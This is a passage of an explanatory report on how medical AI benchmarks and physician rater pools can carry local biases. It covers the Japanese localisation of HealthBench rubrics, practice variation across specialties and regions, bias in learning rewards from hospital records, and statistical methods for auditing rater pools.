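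The researchers then had 18 language models answer the cases, and an automated grader scored the answers with both the translated and the localised rubrics. In 44 cases the conversation was the same in both versions, so the grader could score the same answers twice. Its verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria that the project had modified. On criteria with identical wording, its verdict still changed 7.3% of the time, because the grader is not perfectly consistent. Roughly ten of the 17.7 percentage points are therefore due to the changes in the rubric.

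The size of the effect depended on the kind of change.

| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| New translation with the same meaning | 10.7% |
| General edit, or rewrite by a specialist | 17.8–19.1% |
| Adaptation to Japan | 25.5% |
| Change made in the later reviews | 28.3% |

Rewording a criterion thus made little difference, while adapting it to Japanese healthcare changed about one verdict in four.

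The effect on a single question can be large. In one case about chest pain, the patient had originally written in Brazilian Portuguese, and one criterion gave 9 points for telling the patient to call a Brazilian emergency number. Each of the 18 models answered the Japanese version three times, and none of the 54 answers met that criterion. After the physicians replaced the number with 119, Japan's ambulance number, 48 of the same answers met it. An answer from Claude Opus 5.5 that told the patient to call 119 and not to drive scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the localised one.

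Some verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to Japan. About a third of the problems that reviewers flagged were already in HealthBench. In one case, a breastfeeding mother who took an antidepressant asked how to feel less groggy. The rubric deducted 10 points for advising her to skip or split doses without consulting her psychiatrist, but awarded 7 points for suggesting that she might do so when tired. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues trace this contradiction to the merging of several physicians' criteria. The physicians' disagreement stayed in the rubric, so an answer could gain and lose points for the same sentence. The translated rubrics kept such defects and the localised ones fixed them, so the difference between them reflects these repairs as well as adaptation to Japan.

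### Why the ranking of models barely changed

Despite all these changed verdicts, the two rubrics ranked the 18 models in much the same order. The researchers measured the similarity with *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every possible pair of models and checks whether both rubrics put the same one ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and by the published scores, 139 pairs kept their order and 14 switched. Tau is therefore (139 − 14) / 153, or 0.817.

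A ranking can be this stable even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change their order. All 18 models lost the same 9 points over the Brazilian telephone number. Errors can also cancel out within a case, as when an answer misses points for correct local advice but avoids a penalty it deserved. The average score rose by only 0.027 after localisation.

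The translated rubrics may therefore be good enough for picking the best model overall, but they are a poor guide to whether its advice on a particular problem is safe. For example, a model that told a patient in Tokyo to dial the Brazilian number would have scored higher on that criterion than any of the 18 models did.

Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, fell from ninth place on the translated test to fourteenth on the localised one, and four of the five models that overtook it had received additional training in Japanese. These models' scores are close, so their exact order is uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because localised criteria reward knowledge of Japanese healthcare. A Japanese developer choosing among the smaller models could have picked the wrong one by relying on the translated test.

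### Did the physicians agree with HealthBench, or with the draft?

The specialists wrote only 45 of the 1,030 translated criteria, or 4.4%, from scratch. One might conclude that Japanese doctors want nearly the same things from an answer as HealthBench's physicians did. But this figure describes who wrote the new text, not how much of it was new. The specialists accepted GPT-5.5's version of 80.7% of the criteria and kept the plain translation for another 14.5%. If changes of wording alone are left out, about 54% of the criteria that appear in both versions had changed by the end of the project. (That is probably more than in HealthBench as a whole, since the researchers chose cases that needed work.)

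It is harder to know what the specialists would have written without a draft. People who edit a text tend to stay close to it (*anchoring*), and several features of the project encouraged this. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.5 not to add, delete, merge or split criteria, or change their points. The specialists were free to do so, but the project budgeted only 30 minutes per case. With about 13 criteria per case, that is a little over two minutes per criterion, including the time to read the conversation. The final version adds only 10 criteria, drops 18 and changes the points for 14.

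There is some evidence that the specialists did more than approve the drafts automatically. The reviewers in the third stage, who didn't know where each criterion came from, asked for changes to 14.1% of the plain translations but only 5.0% of the accepted drafts. They found five criteria in which foreign assumptions remained. This suggests that the drafts were better than the translations and that the specialists caught most of the obvious errors. But the reviewers were also reading a finished list, where a wrong telephone number is easier to notice than a missing criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues acknowledge that a single specialist may stay too close to the source or the draft, which is why they added the later reviews.

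The 4.4% is therefore weak evidence that professional norms in Japan and in HealthBench's pool are similar. Japanese physicians could test this by writing criteria for the same conversations without seeing the original criteria. If they gave 9 points to something that HealthBench never mentions, such as how to use Japan's telephone advice line for people unsure whether they need an ambulance, that would reveal a difference the existing procedure might miss.

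Two groups of doctors from the same country would also differ somewhat. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much. Physicians in China wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 local cases. When doctors at major Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, a separate group of physicians judged that the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. These cases were hard, because the researchers had removed those on which AI models scored above 50%, and doctors may write shorter answers than a rubric's writers have in mind. Still, the doctors missed two-thirds of the criteria despite working in the same health system as the people who wrote them. A low score on another country's rubric therefore doesn't prove that differences in national norms are the cause unless doctors from that country score well on it.

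### Missing diseases and missing raters

Localisation can adapt a benchmark's existing cases but can't supply missing ones. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for covering few neglected tropical diseases and for using criteria that don't match poorer countries' guidelines. They also argue that its reliance on expert opinion can turn regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into standards. They propose tying each criterion to a clinical guideline, giving more weight to criteria with better evidence, and allowing local conditions to override the general rule. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, the Kenyan researchers ran no evaluation to support their critique.

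*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) supports their complaint about coverage. It examined the queries in existing health benchmarks and found that 39 (0.21%) concerned malaria and 25 (0.13%) concerned tuberculosis, compared with 365 for COVID-19. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year. Even if Kenyan physicians graded every answer in such a benchmark, they would learn almost nothing about how a model handles malaria.

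The complaint about expert opinion is harder to assess. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects the results of real treatments, compared 985 clinical criteria from HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported about 89% of the criteria and contradicted 28 criteria. A language model did the matching, and the researchers estimate its error rate at 3% or less. If that is right, the physicians who wrote the criteria mostly followed published guidance. But guidelines differ between countries, so a criterion can follow one and still be wrong in Nairobi. Basing criteria on guidelines would reduce the effect of physicians' personal idiosyncrasies, but the benchmark would still apply the norms of whichever guidelines were chosen.

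Other projects begin with local contributors. *KGARevion* (2024) describes AfriMed-QA as a collection of 15,275 medical questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries. According to *AfriMed-QA* (2024), Nigeria supplied 7,577 questions, about half of the total, and Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana together supplied 92%. Three of the 16 countries, the Philippines, the United States and Australia, are outside Africa. The collection is far closer to African practice than HealthBench is, but much of it might not match a doctor's practice in Zambia, which supplied two questions.

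None of this shows whether African raters judge answers differently from raters elsewhere. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a study in Kenya, came close to a design that could test this. Panels of physicians rated answers to 507 Kenyan cases without knowing whether a Kenyan clinician or one of five language models had written them. For agreement with guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5, while every model averaged at least 4.25. The clinicians may have given worse or shorter answers, or the raters may have expected tests and drugs that a small Kenyan clinic doesn't have. Separate averages for Kenyan and outside raters would help decide between these explanations, but the study's main results combine everyone's ratings.

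### How much each cause explains

Translation seems to be the least important of the three causes, at least when a good model translates. Myna Bolo answered in English, so translation can't explain its low scores. JHealthBench-L compared two sets of criteria that were both in Japanese, and new translations with the same meaning changed only slightly more verdicts than regrading did.

Translation may matter more when the answers and the criteria are in different languages. In the 2025 study, an automated grader compared Japanese answers with the original English criteria, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, down from 0.479 in English. The biggest fall was in following instructions, from 0.631 to 0.395, while accuracy fell only from 0.604 to 0.536. But other problems also affected this result. One answer advised a patient with diabetes to eat tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. The grader failed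 it partly because it didn't mention foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Under HealthBench's instructions, an answer doesn't need every example that a criterion lists, so the grader may have applied the criterion too literally. The grader's explanation also included the answer's failure to recommend extra protein to help the patient feel full, which would count against it in any country.

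The setting of the cases clearly matters. The Brazilian emergency numbers were correct for the original patient but became wrong when the researchers moved the conversation to Japan. A careful Japanese doctor writing criteria for a patient in Brazil would have chosen the same numbers, so the rater's nationality did not cause the error.

The raters' origin is the most relevant cause for anyone who recruits a pool, but it also has the weakest evidence. The criteria about breastfeeding and IUDs seem to reflect the raters' origin, because they included American law and dollar prices when the questions didn't mention a country. This is still a guess, since the public data don't show who wrote each criterion, and a physician from another country could have assumed that most users were American.

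A direct test would keep the case, its location and its language the same, and change only the raters. For example, Indian and American physicians could grade the same replies to a woman in Mumbai who has been crying every day since giving birth. Both groups would need to know where she lives and what care is available there. Any difference between their grades would then reflect professional norms rather than missing information about her circumstances. JHealthBench-L can't provide this comparison because it changed the raters and the setting together.

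### How the errors could get into training

These studies all tested finished models, and none trained a model on the criteria in question. A bad criterion can spoil a test, but it would affect what a model learns in training only under certain conditions.

The criteria would affect a model's training only if the developer used them, or others by the same pool, as a reward, and if the model's answers differed on the criterion. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and use only the differences between their scores. None of the 54 answers about chest pain gave a Brazilian number, so that criterion would have had no effect under such a method, even though it lowered the test scores so much. The criterion about the cost of an IUD is more dangerous in training, because a general-purpose model will mention American prices in some of its answers, and training would then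 make those answers more common.

The error would also have to recur, because one criterion about fish is unlikely to change a model's behaviour much, but hundreds that assume American insurance could. What the model learned would then have to carry over to users in other countries. That could happen if the training questions, like the one about the IUD, don't say where the user lives, since the model may then default to answers for the United States. A developer can counteract this by giving the trained model its users' location, if the model has also learned the local facts.

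Under these conditions, the model might become long-winded rather than wrong. An answer with both Indian and American prices could meet an Indian patient's need and the American criterion, so adding countries would be an easy way to earn points. The experiments in which rubric training made answers more complete but less concise make this plausible. Longer answers would still be worse for Myna Bolo's users. In earlier work with these communities, the researchers found that many people have limited literacy and prefer brief advice with clear next steps.

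Test errors can also affect a product even when no model is trained on the criteria, because developers often use a benchmark to choose which version of a model to release. If the translated test ranks a general model above one that is more accurate about Japanese healthcare, patients may get the general model's advice.

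## Records of how practice differs by hospital, region and specialty

Doctors within a single country also differ in how they treat the same condition. Researchers have documented these differences for decades in surveys and treatment records, which cover far more doctors than any study of AI answers. Their findings suggest which traits of a rater pool could affect its feedback. Some developers also train models directly on treatment records, which can lead a model to reproduce choices that reflect a hospital's circumstances as if they were its doctors' preferences.

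### Two specialties and one cancer

Urologists can treat prostate cancer that has not spread by removing the prostate, and radiation oncologists can treat it with radiotherapy. In 1998, a team led by Jack Fowler and Michael Barry mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of both specialties in the United States. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) reports the answers of 504 urologists (64% of those contacted) and 559 radiation oncologists (76%).

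The team asked urologists and radiation oncologists about men with a medium-grade tumour and more than ten years to live. Among urologists, 93% preferred surgery, but 72% of radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy were equally good. Still, for most tumour grades, each group was significantly more likely to recommend its own treatment.

A rater giving a pairwise preference can't record that two treatments are equally good. Suppose the 72% of radiation oncologists who saw no difference had to choose and split evenly, and the other 28% all preferred radiotherapy. Radiation oncologists would then choose surgery 36% of the time. Surgery would get most of the labels in any pool where urologists supplied more than about a quarter of them, and the labels would not show that most radiation oncologists considered the treatments equal.

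Urologists and radiation oncologists gave patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, but they may have disagreed about which treatment saves more lives. At the time, randomised trials had not shown that either treatment improved outcomes, according to AHRQ's *Urologists and Radiation Oncologists Agree on Some Aspects of Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2000), a press release from the US government agency that funded the survey. The specialties also differed on a question that didn't involve choosing between their treatments. Among radiation oncologists, 43% supported routine blood tests for prostate cancer in men aged 80 and over, compared with 16% of urologists.

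Lavallée, Fergusson and colleagues (2013), in *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, gave both specialties the same written cases and found that they also differed on when to use radiotherapy after surgery. Medical Xpress (2010) reported on a study of older American patients in which men's treatment varied with the type of specialist they had seen, so specialists' stated preferences probably affect real decisions.

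These preferences can also be hard to change. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990) returned to 227 cancer specialists who had earlier said how they would want to be treated for six urological cancers. They showed the specialists a summary of everyone's choices, which revealed major disagreement, and most kept their original preference. Because the specialists were choosing their own treatment, a wish to earn fees can't easily explain their answers.

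The 1998 figures are too old to predict what either specialty would tell a developer now. At that time, neither specialty favoured watchful waiting, except for men with a short life expectancy and a very favourable prognosis. By 2017, Kim, Tilburt and colleagues were asking both specialties about active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a low-risk cancer and postpone treatment (*A National Survey of Radiation Oncologists and Urologists*). A model trained on old judgements could therefore learn a norm that both specialties have since abandoned.

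### Regions with different habits

Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, spends nearly twice as much per person in some areas as in others, even after adjusting for prices. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) tested whether doctors' opinions explain the difference. They surveyed doctors and patients by post. For their main analysis, they matched the answers of 985 doctors and 1,516 patients in 74 hospital regions to Medicare's spending in those regions.

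The doctors read short descriptions of patients and said what they would do. Cardiologists assessed two patients, aged 75 and 85, with heart failure so severe that they had symptoms at rest. Both were already taking the best available drugs. Guidelines recommended discussing palliative care and advised against further invasive treatment. Primary care doctors assessed only the 85-year-old.

Cutler and colleagues used the answers to define two groups of doctors. The 24% they called "cowboys" would recommend at least one intensive treatment most of the time for every such patient they judged. The 37% they called "comforters" would usually discuss palliative care.

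Together, the two shares explained 36% of the variation between regions in spending on patients' last two years of life. Adding how often doctors scheduled routine follow-up visits raised the figure to 62%. Patients' wishes alone explained only 20%. Spending was 12% higher where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher. Medicare also spent more on heart attack patients in regions with more cowboys, but those patients were no more likely to survive the year.

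These results rest on about 13 doctors per region. The share of cowboys had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across regions, but chance alone would produce about 12 points with samples this small, so the true figure is probably nearer 9. This still matters to a developer who recruits mainly in one city, since a region one standard deviation above the average would have about 33% cowboys, compared with the average of 24%.

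Recording each rater's state would not be enough to reveal such a skew. When Cutler and colleagues chose areas to survey more heavily, they picked Manhattan as an example of high-intensity care and Rochester, also in New York State, as an example of low-intensity care.

Specialty mattered less here than in prostate cancer. For the 85-year-old whom both groups judged, cardiologists were almost as willing as primary care doctors to discuss palliative care (44% and 47%). The overall gap was wider, with 27% of cardiologists and 44% of primary care doctors counted as comforters, but cardiologists had to meet the definition for two patients and primary care doctors for only one. A pool's mix of specialties can thus matter much more for some decisions than for others.

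The survey also shows how far ordinary practice can be from recommended practice. For the 75-year-old, 62% of cardiologists would usually have recommended an implanted defibrillator, although the guidelines advised against one for patients with heart failure this severe. A model trained on feedback from a representative pool of cardiologists would have learned to recommend it too, so a developer who wanted the best available practice would have needed a less representative pool.

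### Small practices, hospitals and teaching hospitals

Cutler and colleagues also found that doctors in group practices were 10 percentage points less likely to be cowboys than those who worked alone or with one partner. Doctors employed by hospitals or by health maintenance organisations, which combine insurance with medical care, were 17 points less likely. These differences remained after adjusting for the doctors' age, sex and mix of patients' insurance. A pool of raters recruited through hospitals might therefore recommend less intensive treatment than one recruited from small practices.

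In the Norwegian records, older doctors sent fewer patients to hospital, but among the American doctors, those 20 years older were 6 percentage points more likely to be cowboys. A pool that is too young could therefore skew advice in either direction, depending on the decision. All the recorded traits together explained only about 6% of the variation in who was a cowboy, so two pools could match on age, sex and workplace and still contain very different doctors.

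The survey did not separate teaching hospitals from community hospitals. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used two sets of intensive care records that allow a rough comparison. Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, and doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. One set came from a teaching hospital in Boston. The other came from 128 hospitals across the United States, including teaching hospitals, but at least 47% of its admissions were to non-teaching hospitals.

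| Admissions with sepsis | Boston teaching hospital | 128 US hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressors | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Needed a ventilator | 54.8% | 49.5% |
| Main diagnosis was heart or circulatory disease | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Average organ failure score (higher is worse) | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Died in hospital | 11.3% | 16.4% |

The Boston doctors used vasopressors and ventilators more often, which may be because their norms favor intervention, because their patients were sicker, or both. Nearly a third of the Boston patients had heart or circulatory disease as the main diagnosis, compared with about a seventh elsewhere, and they had more severe organ failure on average. Those patients might have received the same treatment at any hospital. To find out whether the norms differ, researchers would have to ask doctors from both kinds of hospital about the same patients.

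### Records from a few states

The records used to train medical AI have come from a small number of places. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) reviewed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained diagnostic algorithms on American patients. In 56 of them, at least one group of patients could be traced to a state. California appeared in 22 studies, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Texas appeared in one and Florida in none, although both are among the most populous states, and 33 other states were also missing. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the review, about 60% of the studies with a known location relied only on California, Massachusetts and New York.

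Kaushal and colleagues were concerned about patients, whose diet, income and exposure to chemicals vary by state. But treatment records also contain doctors' decisions, so a model trained on them learns from a sample of doctors that nobody deliberately chose. Many of the algorithms in the review interpreted medical images, and local treatment habits probably matter less for that task than for recommending treatment.

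A later worldwide review of 7,314 studies of clinical AI found that 40.8% of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China, according to the trade publication Health Imaging. These figures don't show whether the American datasets still come from the same few states.

### How a shortage of beds can look like a preference

Inverse reinforcement learning infers doctors' priorities from their recorded decisions and expresses them as a reward, but that reward can reflect the circumstances of one hospital. The developer uses the available data to describe each patient's condition and the doctor's possible actions. The algorithm then tests different rewards and keeps the one that would make a doctor pursuing it most likely to have made the recorded decisions.

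Suppose that two hospitals treat the same kinds of patient recovering from pneumonia. (The example is invented.) Doctors at both hospitals think another night on the ward is better than going home, by 1 point of reward. But when the ward is full, keeping one patient leaves another waiting in the emergency department, which the doctors count as a cost of 3 points. For a single decision like this, the link between reward and choice has the same form as in a reward model:

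P(discharge) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

where g is the reward for discharge minus the reward for another night. If there is a free bed, g is −1, and the doctors discharge 27% of these patients. If the ward is full, g is −1 + 3 = 2, and they discharge 88%.

Hospital A's ward is full on 10% of days and hospital B's on 80%. If the records don't include the number of free beds, the algorithm has to fit a single value of g to all the decisions at each hospital.

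| | Days with a full ward | Patients discharged | Inferred g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10% | 33% | −0.71 |
| Hospital B | 80% | 76% | +1.15 |

The algorithm infers that doctors at hospital B prefer early discharge, but they hold exactly the same views as their colleagues at hospital A and would rather keep these patients. A model trained to maximise the reward inferred for hospital B would send patients home early even from a hospital with empty beds.

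Adding bed occupancy to the records would fix this example, because the algorithm could compare days when the hospital was full with other days. But if hospital B were always full, its records would have no other days to compare. The algorithm then couldn't tell whether doctors preferred another night by 1 point but faced a 3-point penalty for using a bed, or preferred discharge by 2 points and faced no penalty. Doctors would discharge 88% of patients in either case.

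Close agreement with the recorded decisions doesn't show which explanation is right. In the ventilator example from *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the treatment policy based on the inferred reward matched the clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6% of the time, but other rewards could have led to the same decisions. The method estimates how probable different rewards are, which shows how uncertain the answer is, but it can't show the effect of something missing from the records.

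Removing unusual decisions before learning the reward, as in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, could make the error worse. The decisions to keep 24% of patients another night at hospital B might look unusual, but most of these patients stayed because a bed was free and their doctors could follow their own judgement.

Doctors' notes may help when numerical data are ambiguous. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* treats any reward as an imperfect observation of the underlying objective and uses clinical narratives as further evidence. A note such as "sent home early, no beds" would resolve the ambiguity at hospital B, if doctors wrote such notes reliably.

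### The AI Clinician and later work

Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. They chose its reward themselves instead of inferring it, giving +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They trained the system on 80% of 17,083 admissions to the Boston hospital, with each patient's condition and treatment recorded in four-hour steps.

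The hospital's usual practice still limited what the system could recommend. For safety, the researchers allowed only treatments that clinicians there had used fairly often for patients in a similar condition. The AI Clinician could therefore find the best of the Boston hospital's usual treatments, but not one that its doctors rarely tried for such patients.

The researchers also had to guess what some doctors were trying to achieve. Doctors who judge treatment futile may stop it and no longer aim for survival. To exclude these patients, the researchers removed anyone who had received vasopressors, had come off them by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. The rule is sensible, but a decision to let a patient die in comfort can look the same in the records as a mistaken decision to stop a drug.

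When the researchers tested the system on the 128 other hospitals, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the system would have recommended them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This doesn't show that the recommendations were better, because a patient who deteriorates unexpectedly may both need an unusual dose and be more likely to die. Komorowski and colleagues called for clinical trials.

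Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, later trained a similar system on records from 14 academic and community hospitals. Using more hospitals reduces the influence of any single hospital's habits, but all 14 belonged to the same health system in Pennsylvania, so they may have shared protocols and managers.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) examined how a recommendation changes the variation between doctors. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for written sepsis cases. Each doctor saw some cases with no added information, some with other doctors' doses, and some with a recommendation from the AI Clinician. The AI's recommendation moved the average fluid dose by about 90 millilitres an hour. Seeing other doctors' doses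 moved it by 70, which was not statistically significant.

The doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than they would normally give, and more varied when it was higher. The 86 doctors were a convenience sample, so others might react differently. Still, the result complicates the use of records from hospitals that have installed such a system, because a model trained on them would learn partly from the doctors and partly from the earlier model, in proportions that differ from one decision to the next.

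### Different patients, payments and places

When records are used to compare two groups of doctors, the groups have usually treated different patients. *The effect of selection and referral biases*, a study of prostate cancer in Ontario, explains that a urologist usually makes the diagnosis. Whether the man then sees a radiation oncologist depends partly on his tumour, age and other illnesses, and on what he and the urologist prefer. If older men are more likely to be referred, radiation oncologists' records will show less surgery even if both specialties would treat any given man the same way. The 1998 survey avoided this problem because both groups answered questions about the same hypothetical men.

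Asking doctors how they would treat a patient doesn't remove the effects of money and resources from their answers. Cutler and colleagues assumed that doctors answered as they would act in their own practice, given its finances and shortages. Only 9% of the doctors said they had at least sometimes intervened because of their practice's financial incentives, and adding payment and workplace to the analysis explained little more of the regional differences in spending. But doctors may not notice financial motives or admit to them. All the doctors worked in the American system, so the study can't show how much payment rules contribute to differences between countries.

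Patients who move between regions provide better evidence. Cutler and colleagues cite a study by Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, who followed Medicare patients who moved to areas with higher or lower spending. About half of the difference in spending between areas came from the supply of care, which includes doctors' habits and local resources, and the rest from the patients. A developer who attributed the whole difference to professional norms would therefore overstate their effect at least twofold.

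Cutler and colleagues also cite research by Molitor, who found that cardiologists adapted to local practice when they moved to a region where treatment was more or less aggressive. They may have adopted their new colleagues' norms or responded to new equipment and staffing.

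## How a pool could be audited

Surveys and treatment records can only suggest which traits might skew a pool. An audit compares a particular pool's judgements with those of the people it should represent, which can show whether that pool is skewed. The developer has to decide who those people are before the audit begins.

### Choosing the target

One option is to match the pool to the profession as it practises. A company that picks only the doctors it considers wisest makes its own idea of good medicine the standard for millions of people who never agreed to it. Matching the profession leaves the company less room to do that and makes the model's advice fit local health services. A chatbot much more cautious than local doctors could fill emergency departments with patients whom the doctors there then send home. An auditor can also check the pool against licensing registers, which list the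 members of a profession, but has no such list of its wisest members.

The main objection to a representative pool is that it would pass on common practice even when that practice is poor, such as the American cardiologists' preference for defibrillators that the guidelines advised against. Professional knowledge can even cause errors in simple factual tasks. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people marked whether a text stated a particular medical relationship. Medical experts were more likely than non-experts to mark a relationship as stated when it wasn't, because they already knew it was real.

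One reply is to treat facts and norms differently. Whether a dose is toxic doesn't depend on how many doctors think it is, so factual criteria should follow the best evidence even if most of the profession disagrees. But clinical trials can't settle how many needless admissions are worth accepting to catch one heart attack in time. For questions like that, a developer needs the judgement of a representative pool.

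Separating normative criteria from factual ones seems right in principle, but it is hard to do. The language models that sorted HealthBench's criteria agreed only moderately on which were normative. A single judgement can also involve both. A doctor who sends every dizzy patient to hospital may be unusually unwilling to miss a stroke, which is a matter of norms, or may overestimate how often dizziness means a stroke, which is a factual mistake. An auditor can test which it is by giving raters the best estimate of the risk before they choose. If two groups of doctors who had disagreed then agree, their disagreement was probably about the facts.

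A pool that matches the profession still leaves out the people affected by the profession's decisions, such as patients and lawyers' clients. Díaz and Smith argue that developers should also recognise knowledge that people gain outside formal training. They cite a study in which graduate students of social work and people from the communities concerned labelled tweets that might predict gang violence in Chicago. The students missed details about gang interactions, despite their formal training and preparation by community members. The study didn't involve doctors and patients, and Díaz and Smith say it is unclear whether the differences between the two groups affected the model's performance.

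A developer could have professionals estimate the consequences of each answer and have patients weigh those consequences. Patients can't judge whether a dose is toxic, but they can say whether they would accept a night in hospital to avoid a 1-in-200 chance of a missed heart attack. In law, the lawyer would estimate the chance of winning and the client would decide whether to risk a trial. Patient panels need auditing too, since people with time to join one may differ from most patients.

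### Comparing the pool with a register

The cheapest part of an audit is comparing each group of raters' share of the labels with that group's share of the target population. Eckman and colleagues recommend taking the population figures from a census or a high-quality survey and asking raters about the same traits it measures. For licensed professions, an auditor could use a licensing register or official workforce statistics.

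An auditor who uses a register has to check whether it includes doctors who have retired or moved into management. The auditor also has to decide whether to count doctors or consultations. If full-time doctors are 60% of a profession and each sees twice as many patients as a part-time colleague, they provide 75% of the consultations. A pool with 60% full-time doctors would match the profession by number of doctors but underrepresent full-time doctors by share of consultations.

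Comparing traits can't prove that a pool is representative. Eckman and colleagues note that adjusting for a trait reduces bias only if it correlates with the raters' judgements, and that raters sometimes give inaccurate information about themselves. An auditor can use the register to check a doctor's specialty but not how cautious she is.

### Asking professionals outside the pool

A better test is to compare the pool's ratings with those of professionals whom the developer didn't recruit. The auditor draws a random sample from the profession's register and pays those professionals to rate some of the answers that the pool has already rated. The comparison can reveal a bias even if nobody has recorded the trait that causes it.

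Most of the items both groups rate should concern norms on which opinion is closely divided, because a small shift in the pool can reverse what a model learns about them. A few factual items serve as a control. If the groups disagree about a toxic dose, for example, one may have misunderstood the task or lack the necessary knowledge. The auditor should also show each rater some items twice, to distinguish lasting standards from momentary lapses.

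If an outside sample rated the cases from *Sense and Sensitivity* without seeing the worked examples the researchers used to train the pool, any difference in ratings could come from the examples or from who was in the pool. To separate these causes, the auditor can show the examples to a random half of the outside sample. If only that half agrees with the pool, the pool probably learned the norm from the examples. If both halves differ from the pool in the same way, recruitment is the more likely cause.

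The outside sample can have its own selection bias, because some doctors will decline to take part. Suppose 60% take part, and 45% of those prefer to refer a patient. The share of all invited doctors who prefer to refer could be anywhere from 27%, if everyone who declined would wait, to 67%, if they would all refer. Those who declined are unlikely to be unanimous, and the auditor can narrow the range by paying some of them more to answer a few items. High response rates are possible, as the 1998 prostate cancer survey showed.

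The auditor should compare the groups item by item, because averages can hide opposite preferences.

### How many judgements the comparison needs

The number of judgements depends mainly on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of each group that prefer an answer, a standard approximation for the number needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

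The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups actually agree. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For preferences of 70% and 60%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 353

The table shows how quickly the number grows as the gap narrows.

| Preference in each group | Independent judgements per group |
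|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | about 12 |
| 70% and 45% | about 57 |
| 70% and 60% | about 353 |
| 52% and 48% | about 2,450 |

A small audit could detect the hypothetical disagreement between specialists and community doctors in the first row. The last row is more troublesome because the two groups have opposite majorities, so models trained on them could learn opposite norms, but almost no audit would be big enough to detect the difference.

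Each judgement of a single item has to come from a different rater, so detecting a gap between 70% and 60% would take 353 raters in each group, more than HealthBench's entire pool of 262. A more practical audit would combine similar items, such as 20 cases in which the patient may or may not need to go to hospital tonight. Judgements by the same doctor are not independent, so the auditor has to multiply the number of judgements by the design effect. If differences between doctors account for 10% of the variation, 20 cases per doctor give a design effect of 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,020 judgements from 51 doctors. At five minutes a case and $200 an hour, the rate for US physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*, each group would cost about $17,000.

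Testing many items separately creates false alarms. If two groups agree on everything and an auditor compares them on 200 items, about ten differences will look significant by chance at the 5 percent level. The auditor can check the flagged items with a new sample of raters.

A small audit can also miss a real difference between groups. If about 70% of judgements in one group and 60% in the other favour the same answer, with 50 independent judgements from each, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 19 percentage points. A developer who reports "no significant difference" has therefore not shown that the groups agree. Publishing the margin of error would let readers see how large a difference the audit could have missed.

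### Testing the reward model against each group

The auditor next checks whether differences between groups have affected the reward model. This requires the developer to have kept some judgements from each group out of training.

Auditors can compare the model's predicted probability of each choice with the proportion of raters who made it. Eckman and colleagues call the average gap between the two the *absolute calibration bias*. This comparison is more informative than counting how often the model agrees with each group, which can be misleading. If 30% of community doctors would refer a patient and 70% would wait, even a model that favours waiting can agree with only 70% of them.

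In the referral example, the model trained mostly on specialists predicted a 70% preference for referral. The actual preference was 80% among specialists, 30% among community doctors and 45% across the whole profession. The model was therefore off by 10 percentage points for specialists, 40 for community doctors and 25 for the profession. A test that used only the original pool would have found no error.

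An audit should separately score items on which raters are closely divided. Eckman and colleagues did this in their simulations for tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had marked as offensive, and found that skewed pools harmed calibration there too. Rare labels caused problems. Annotators had marked only about 17% of the data as hate speech, and in tests on all the tweets, hate-speech models from skewed pools sometimes appeared better calibrated than those from representative pools. For the same reason, a medical audit might need extra cases of rare emergencies.

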